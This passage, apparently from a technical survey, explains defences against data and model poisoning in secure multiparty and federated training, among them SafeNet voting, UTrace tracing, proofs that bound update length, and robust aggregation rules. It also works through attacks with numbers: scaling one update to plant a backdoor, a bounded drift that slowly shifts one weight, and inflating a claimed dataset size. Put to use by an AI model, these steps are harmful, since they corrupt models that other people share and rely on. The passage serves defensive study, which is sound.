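The overhead is easier to tolerate when MPC does only a small part of the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) studies vehicles that train a traffic-sign classifier locally and use MPC to combine the results. The fastest semi-honest protocols took about 30 seconds. A protocol with malicious security and an honest majority added overhead that the paper calls moderate. It also needed more preparation, which the vehicles could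 do while not in use.

#### Checking only part of the computation

Jagielski and colleagues suggest protecting only the most vulnerable steps against malicious servers and leaving the rest with semi-honest security. Amplifying poisoned data requires tampering with the softmax or sigmoid, which training computes once per record regardless of how many weights the model has. In one system they cite, softmax takes less than 1% of the computing time, so a maliciously secure version would add little to the total. This protection would stop the amplification of poisoned data and the membership attacks, but not the backdoors that a server creates by adding a gradient directly.

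The servers could defend against those backdoors by checking a random sample of multiplications. If they checked 1%, they would catch a server that tampered with 61 multiplications about 46% of the time. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation. But if the server put the whole error of 61 into one multiplication, they would catch it only 1% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues don't know how to build an efficient protocol that checks only a sample, and they warn that attackers might adapt to such defences.

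A protocol with full malicious security would catch server B in both cases. It would still accept the 70 poisoned images from a dishonest data owner, because it protects the computation but does not check whether the training data is poisoned. It would also stop a server from amplifying a weak poisoning attack, but the data owner could submit more mislabelled records instead.

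## Defences against poisoning that run under secure computation

To limit the harm from poisoned data, the parties have to agree on a different function for the servers to compute.

### Letting separately trained models vote

Chaudhari and colleagues proposed such a function in 2022. Their defence, SafeNet, never trains a model on the pooled data:

1. Each data owner sets aside a tenth of its records for validation and trains a model on the rest, on its own computers.
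2. The owner secret-shares the model and the validation records with the servers.
3. The servers test every model on all the owners' validation records and exclude any model whose accuracy is below an agreed threshold.
4. To make a prediction, the servers run the remaining models and return the class with the most votes.

The servers do all of this on shares, so they don't learn the models, the votes or even which models they excluded.

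A dishonest owner gets only one vote, even if it changes all its records or skips the training and submits any model it likes. The accuracy test removes inaccurate models but is unlikely to remove one with a well-made backdoor, because such a model does well on ordinary records. In the experiments, the attacker trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned records so that its model would pass the test.

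#### How many poisoned owners the vote tolerates

Suppose $t$ of the $m$ owners are dishonest, their models all pass the accuracy test, and they all vote for the same wrong class. Each of the other $m - t$ models is wrong with probability $p$, so on average $p(m-t)$ of them also vote wrongly. The expected number of wrong votes is below half if

$$p(m-t) + t < \frac{m}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad t < \frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}.$$

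With 20 owners and an error rate of 10%, the limit is 8.9, so the vote tolerates 8 poisoned owners.

Close to this limit, "tolerates" is a weak claim. Chaudhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the vote is correct. The table compares this bound with an exact calculation for 20 owners and an error rate of 10%, counting ties as errors and assuming no honest model fails the accuracy test.

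| Poisoned owners | Proven lower bound | Exact probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 4 | 92% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 71% | 96% |
| 8 | 18% | 66% |

Both columns assume that the honest models make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely for models trained on similar data. If all the honest models failed on the same tenth of the inputs, the vote would be wrong on that tenth even without poisoning.

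An average error rate can also hide large differences between inputs. On images that honest models get wrong 40% of the time, the formula allows only 3 poisoned owners out of 20.

#### A certificate for one prediction

The vote count gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on independent errors. Suppose 14 models vote for one class and 6 for another. A dishonest owner can do the most damage by switching its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After three switches, the count is 11 to 9 and the answer is the same. A fourth makes it 10 to 10. The prediction therefore withstands 3 poisoned owners, or in general

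$$\left\lceil \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two highest counts.

This works because an owner can't influence the models that others train. An owner could still submit false validation records to make honest models fail the accuracy test, and the formula doesn't account for this. The omission hardly matters when the threshold is low. One of ten owners supplies a tenth of the validation records, so it can lower a model's measured accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Chaudhari and colleagues work through an example with a threshold of only 30%.

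The certificate covers poisoned owners but not altered test inputs. Suppose 20 owners each train a version of the small classifier, with weights close to 3 and −2. All 20 models output "yes" at (1, 1), so the certificate withstands 9 poisoned owners. If someone changes the input to (0.7, 1.3), all 20 models output "no", and this wrong output gets an equally strong certificate. A guarantee that meets Rose and Oprea's 2026 definition would have to cover both kinds of change.

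The servers can also add random noise to the vote counts. Replacing one owner's model changes at most two counts by one each, so Laplace noise with scale $2/\varepsilon$ makes each answer $\varepsilon$-differentially private for an owner's whole dataset. This limits attacks that reveal facts about an owner's data as a whole. With the noise, the certificate holds only with some probability, because the true counts are uncertain.

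#### Results and costs

When the task was to tell 1s from 7s, a backdoor attack succeeded every time against ordinary secure training but never against SafeNet, even when 9 of the 20 owners had poisoned data. The table shows how often attacks by a single owner succeeded on two harder tasks.

| Task | Attack | Ordinary secure training | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, 20 owners | Backdoor | 100% | 4% |
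| | Chosen images, easy | 83% | 1% |
| | Chosen images, hard | 90% | 10% |
| Clothes, 10 owners | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| | Chosen images, easy | 100% | 0% |
| | Chosen images, hard | 100% | 32% |

Honest models often predict different labels for hard images, so one extra vote can decide the result. Some of the 32% may also be images the ensemble would have misclassified without an attack.

Voting is somewhat less accurate than training on the pooled data when each owner has too little data to train a good model. On CIFAR-10 with ten owners, a single owner's model was 54.0% accurate, the ensemble 62.8%, and a model trained on the pooled data 65%. For 51.9% of the test images, the ensemble's answer was correct and one poisoned owner could not have changed it. For two poisoned owners, the figure was 39.8%.

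SafeNet makes training much faster, because the servers only test the finished models. For the clothing classifier with four servers and malicious security, it reduced the time from 3.9 hours to 6 minutes and the data exchanged from 2.8 terabytes to 76 gigabytes. These figures leave out the time the owners spend training their own models, but that training is much faster because it runs without MPC.

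Predictions are slower because the servers have to run every model. A prediction by the ten clothing models took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.5 for a single model. If all the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared layers once. This reduced the overhead to about 60%. However, a flaw in the public model would affect every vote.

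#### Owners with very different data

SafeNet also needs the owners to have similar data. Chaudhari and colleagues tested it on clothing pictures split more and more unevenly among the owners. It worked fairly well when the differences were moderate. In the most extreme case, where each owner had pictures from only a few classes, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the shared validation records and SafeNet no longer protected against poisoning.

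The owners would notice such low accuracy before using the ensemble, and Chaudhari and colleagues advise against SafeNet in that case. The owners could instead train one model on their pooled data, but it would again be vulnerable to poisoning. Owners with very different data also have the most to gain from pooling it. If 20 hospitals each have two patients with a rare disease, a joint model can learn from 40 cases, but a local model is unlikely to learn much from two.

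### Tracing a bad prediction to a data owner

If the owners train one model on the pooled data, they can at least find out who poisoned it. UTrace (Rose et al., 2024) ranks the owners by comparing gradients, which show how each training record changes the model's weights.

During training, the servers save several intermediate versions of the model and, for each version, a compressed gradient of every record. All of this stays in shared form. When a client reports a mistake, the servers compute the gradient that would teach the model this wrong answer and compare it with the saved ones. The score of a training record $z$ for a reported mistake $\hat z$ is

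$$I(z, \hat z) = \sum_{s} \eta_s \cos\big(g_s(z),\, g_s(\hat z)\big),$$

where $s$ runs over the saved versions, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at the time and $g_s$ is the gradient. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, suppose images have three pixels: the corner, one that is white in both 1s and 7s, and one that is white only in 7s. A 1 is then (0, 1, 0) and a 7 is (0, 1, 1). The attacker adds copies of (1, 1, 0), a 1 with a white corner, to the training data and labels them 7. Later, a client reports that the model classified such an image as a 7. In logistic regression, a training image labelled 7 moves the weights towards its pixel values, and one labelled 1 moves them away from its pixel values.

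| Training record | Direction of its push | Similarity to the reported mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 1, labelled 7 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Honest 7 | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Honest 1 | (0, −1, 0) | −0.71 |

UTrace averages only the $k$ highest of these scores for each owner, because a few poisoned records barely change the average over all of an owner's records. For example, an honest owner with equal numbers of 1s and 7s averages −0.10 over all its records, and an owner with 10 poisoned records among 1,000 averages −0.09. With $k = 10$, the honest owner scores 0.5 and the dishonest one scores 1. Rose and colleagues found that $k = 32$ worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10.

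#### Why removing one owner's data can mislead

Camel, an earlier system, approximately removes the influence of each owner's data from the model in turn and checks whether this corrects the mistake. This fails if two owners supplied the same poison, because the backdoor remains when only one owner's data is removed. Gradient similarity avoids the problem because a record's score doesn't depend on whether someone else supplied a copy.

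Rose and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with ten owners. They set the accusation threshold so that they would wrongly accuse about 0.1% of owners when nobody had poisoned the data. The table shows what share of the owners with poisoned data each method identified.

| Attack | UTrace, 1 poisoned owner | UTrace, 4 poisoned owners | Forgetting, 1 poisoned owner | Forgetting, 4 poisoned owners |
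|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor designed to defeat forgetting | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| False labels on one type of image | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Chosen image, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |

Forgetting worked well on the simple backdoor, but it also flagged 2.5% of the innocent owners when one owner was guilty. Neither method reliably identified the attackers in the last two attacks, where the attacker makes small changes to images and keeps their correct labels, so the poison looks much like clean data.

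The ranking can still help when no score is high enough to accuse anyone. In the attack on a chosen image with correct labels, UTrace always ranked a guilty owner first, so investigators would have known which owner to examine first.

#### What tracing costs and assumes

Tracing requires computing and compressing gradients in advance, which for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours with semi-honest security and 1,372 hours (57 days) with malicious security. Camel needed about twice as long. Rose and colleagues describe this preparation as a fraction of what it takes to train the model under MPC.

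Each trace then took about 45 seconds with semi-honest security and just over 3 minutes with malicious security. Over a slow long-distance connection, these times rose to 1.8 hours and 6.2 hours. Camel was faster at this stage because it runs one prediction per owner, while UTrace processes every saved version of the model.

UTrace assumes that clients report real mistakes, so a dishonest client could submit an input designed to incriminate an innocent owner. Rose and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic commitments, which could work like Arc's receipts and show that a reported prediction was made.

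The method also assumes that poisoned records push the model in the same direction as the mistake they cause. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around this by corrupting a network's earlier layers less directly, but they didn't build such an attack. Tracing also starts only after someone notices a wrong answer, so it can't prevent the first one.

### When the server sees only a sum

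An ordinary federated learning server could reject an update that looks unusual. With secure aggregation, it sees only the total.

In the earlier example, two participants have updates of 4 and 7 and use a mask of 30. If the first submits an update of 400 instead of 4, the server receives 430 and −23, which add up to 407. The total may look suspicious, but the server can't tell which participant is responsible. *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation makes malicious behaviour harder to detect, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes secure aggregation as protecting only confidentiality.

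A single participant can do a lot of damage this way. If the server averages 30 updates, a participant can multiply its own by 30 to cancel the division. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *RoFL* on a digit classifier with 30 participants per round, and one malicious participant planted a backdoor in a single round. The same attack worked on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 40 participants per round and an update multiplied by 100.

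### Proving that a hidden update is valid

Participants can prove that their updates meet a condition without revealing the updates. Prio (2017) does this with several servers. Each participant splits its contribution into shares and attaches a proof, also split into shares, that the contribution passes a public test. The servers exchange a few messages to check the proof and learn only whether the contribution passed.

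In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a false proof passes with probability at most $(2M-2)/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $M$ is the number of multiplications in the test and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the modulus. With 1,000 multiplications and a 61-bit modulus, this is less than one in a quadrillion. The contribution stays private if at least one server is honest, but the check is reliable only if every server is honest.

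Federated learning usually has only one server, so EIFFeL, a system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, lets the participants check each other's proofs. Because some participants may lie about the results, EIFFeL uses a form of secret sharing that can correct errors. For example, to share the number 4, a participant can draw the line $4 + 3x$ and give four others its values at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, which are 7, 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these determine the line and therefore the secret. If the third person reports 20 instead of 13, the other three points still lie on one line, so the server can identify the false share and ignore it.

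Real shares use arithmetic with a modulus and curves of higher degree, so a group of malicious participants can't combine its shares to recover the secret. The correction works if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious.

EIFFeL removes invalid updates and adds up the rest. A system that could only detect them would have to abandon the round, so one participant could stop training by sending an invalid update in every round. With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without an attack. Each round took 2.4 seconds.

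#### Limiting the size of an update

RoFL limits the length of each update. Participants commit to their masked updates and prove that the updates are within the limit, and a single server checks the proofs.

*Armadillo* (2025), another design with one server, bases its proofs on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the limit on an update's length is 6. The update (3, 4) has length 5, so the squared limit minus the squared length is 36 − 25 = 11, which the participant can write as 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. For the update (6, 5), the difference is 36 − 61 = −25, which can't be a sum of squares.

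With a modulus of 101, however, −25 is the same as 76, which is 64 + 4 + 4 + 4. A participant could use this to pass off the long update as a short one. The proof must therefore also show that the numbers are too small to wrap around.

A limit on each update doesn't help much if an attacker can submit many. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this with group signatures, which let the server recognise repeated submissions from one participant. The system also scales every update to the same length before adding it to the others. In the basic version, the server checks the lengths, so the protection fails if the server colludes with a participant. An extension replaces the server's check with proofs from the participants.

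### What a bounded update can still do

Lycklama and colleagues found that a length limit stopped the single-round attack, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. Without a limit, an attacker who took part in every round could keep a backdoor working more than 95% of the time on the digit classifier and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, a limit also stopped this repeated attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

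Limits helped much less when the targeted inputs were rare, such as when the attacker tried to make the model read a 7 with a bar through it as a 1. Few honest participants have such images, so few of their updates push the model back towards the correct answer.

The white corner pixel is an extreme case, because honest updates never change its weight. Suppose the server averages 30 updates and limits the length of each one to 1. A malicious participant can stay within that limit every round, put its whole update into the corner pixel's weight, and raise that weight by 1/30 per round. After a little over 180 rounds, the weight exceeds 6, and the model classifies a typical 1 with a white corner as a 7.

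Later attacks have further weakened the case for limits. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that a single malicious participant who adapts to the defence can plant a backdoor unless the limit is so strict that it greatly reduces accuracy. The more favourable result from 2021 covered only the adaptive attacks known at the time.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking* mentions proofs that would show not only the length of an update but also that a participant carried out a training step correctly. These would stop participants from inventing updates, but a participant could still train correctly on poisoned data.

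### Comparing updates on several servers

Robust aggregation rules compare the updates with each other, whereas a length limit applies to each update separately. If five participants propose changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 400 to one weight, the average is 81.6, but the median is 2. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, is 2.33.

Krum, a rule from 2017, selects one participant's whole update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ closest others, where $n$ is the number of participants and $f$ is the number who may be malicious, and selects the update with the lowest score. For example, if five participants, one of them malicious, send the updates 1, 2, 2, 3 and 400, Krum scores each update using its two closest others. Each update of 2 scores 1, the updates of 1 and 3 each score 2, and the update of 400 scores over 300,000, so Krum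 selects an update of 2.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) explains that Krum's formal guarantee requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. With four participants, the guarantee doesn't cover even a single attacker. It therefore suits a network of phones better than a small group of companies.

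A server that receives only the sum of the updates can't apply any of these rules, but if the participants secret-share their updates among several servers, those servers can compute the rules under MPC. The amount of computation depends on the rule. For 30 participants and a model with a million weights, Krum needs the distances between 435 pairs of updates, which takes 435 million multiplications but few comparisons. Finding the median by sorting 30 values for every weight takes more than 100 million comparisons, whereas the drug-screening model needed only 12,624.

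In 2021, Lycklama and colleagues considered the overhead of such rules under general-purpose MPC prohibitive. They also thought it hard in practice to find several servers that participants could trust not to collude. *PRoVeFL* (2026) builds Krum, the trimmed mean and a rule called FLTrust into a system for private and verifiable aggregation. FLTrust requires a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to updates that agree with one computed on that dataset.

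MPC hides the updates from the servers but doesn't fix the weaknesses of the aggregation rules. Krum assumes that honest updates are close together, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when participants have different kinds of data. An honest hospital with unusual patients may then send an update that is further from the others than a careful attacker's.

Another rule, the median of means, divides the participants into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It would suit secure aggregation because the server needs only one sum per group. Suppose three groups have averages of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, and the attacker is in the first. If the attacker sends an update large enough to raise that group's average to 100, the median moves from 2.2 to 2.5. The attacker can't push the median any higher, but it can cause the same shift in every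 round. *Hammer and Anvil* reports that an adaptive attacker can skew the result in this way despite the rule's proven limit on each update's effect.

The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that sharing updates among several servers can improve robustness by reducing the risk from a single point of failure. This protects the system if a server fails, but not if a participant sends a harmful update.

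### The claim that MPC aggregation mitigates model poisoning

Some papers nevertheless present secure aggregation itself as a defence. *MPCFL* (Kaminaga, Awaysheh and colleagues, 2023) lists model poisoning among the attacks that its system mitigates in practice. Participants secret-share their models among three servers, which compute a weighted average on the Sharemind platform and return it to the participants.

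The paper gives two reasons for the claim. One is that the system provides "end-to-end security", which here means that the servers compute the average correctly without seeing the models, as long as enough servers follow the protocol. The other is that Sharemind's access control keeps out unauthorised users and prevents participants from reading or changing each other's models.

These measures would stop an outsider from submitting an update or altering someone else's. But an authorised participant can still send malicious updates to corrupt the joint model, which is how Kaminaga and colleagues define model poisoning. Suppose two honest participants send the value 2 for some weight, and a third wants the average to be 10. The third sends 26, and the servers correctly compute (2 + 2 + 26) / 3 = 10.

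The weighting makes this even easier. Each participant reports its own weight, which depends on the size of its dataset. If one of three participants with 20,000 images each claimed to have 200,000, it would get 83% of the total weight. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, uses an unweighted average to rule this out.

The experiments don't test the claim either, because they didn't include a malicious participant. Three participants, each with an equal, random share of the data, trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of daily activities. Kaminaga and colleagues showed that the aggregation is practical, with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 7 to 16 seconds per aggregation, and that it hides individual models from the servers.

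They planned to try other aggregation rules in later work. With a median instead of an average, the attacker's 26 would have had no effect in this example, because the median of 2, 2 and 26 is 2.
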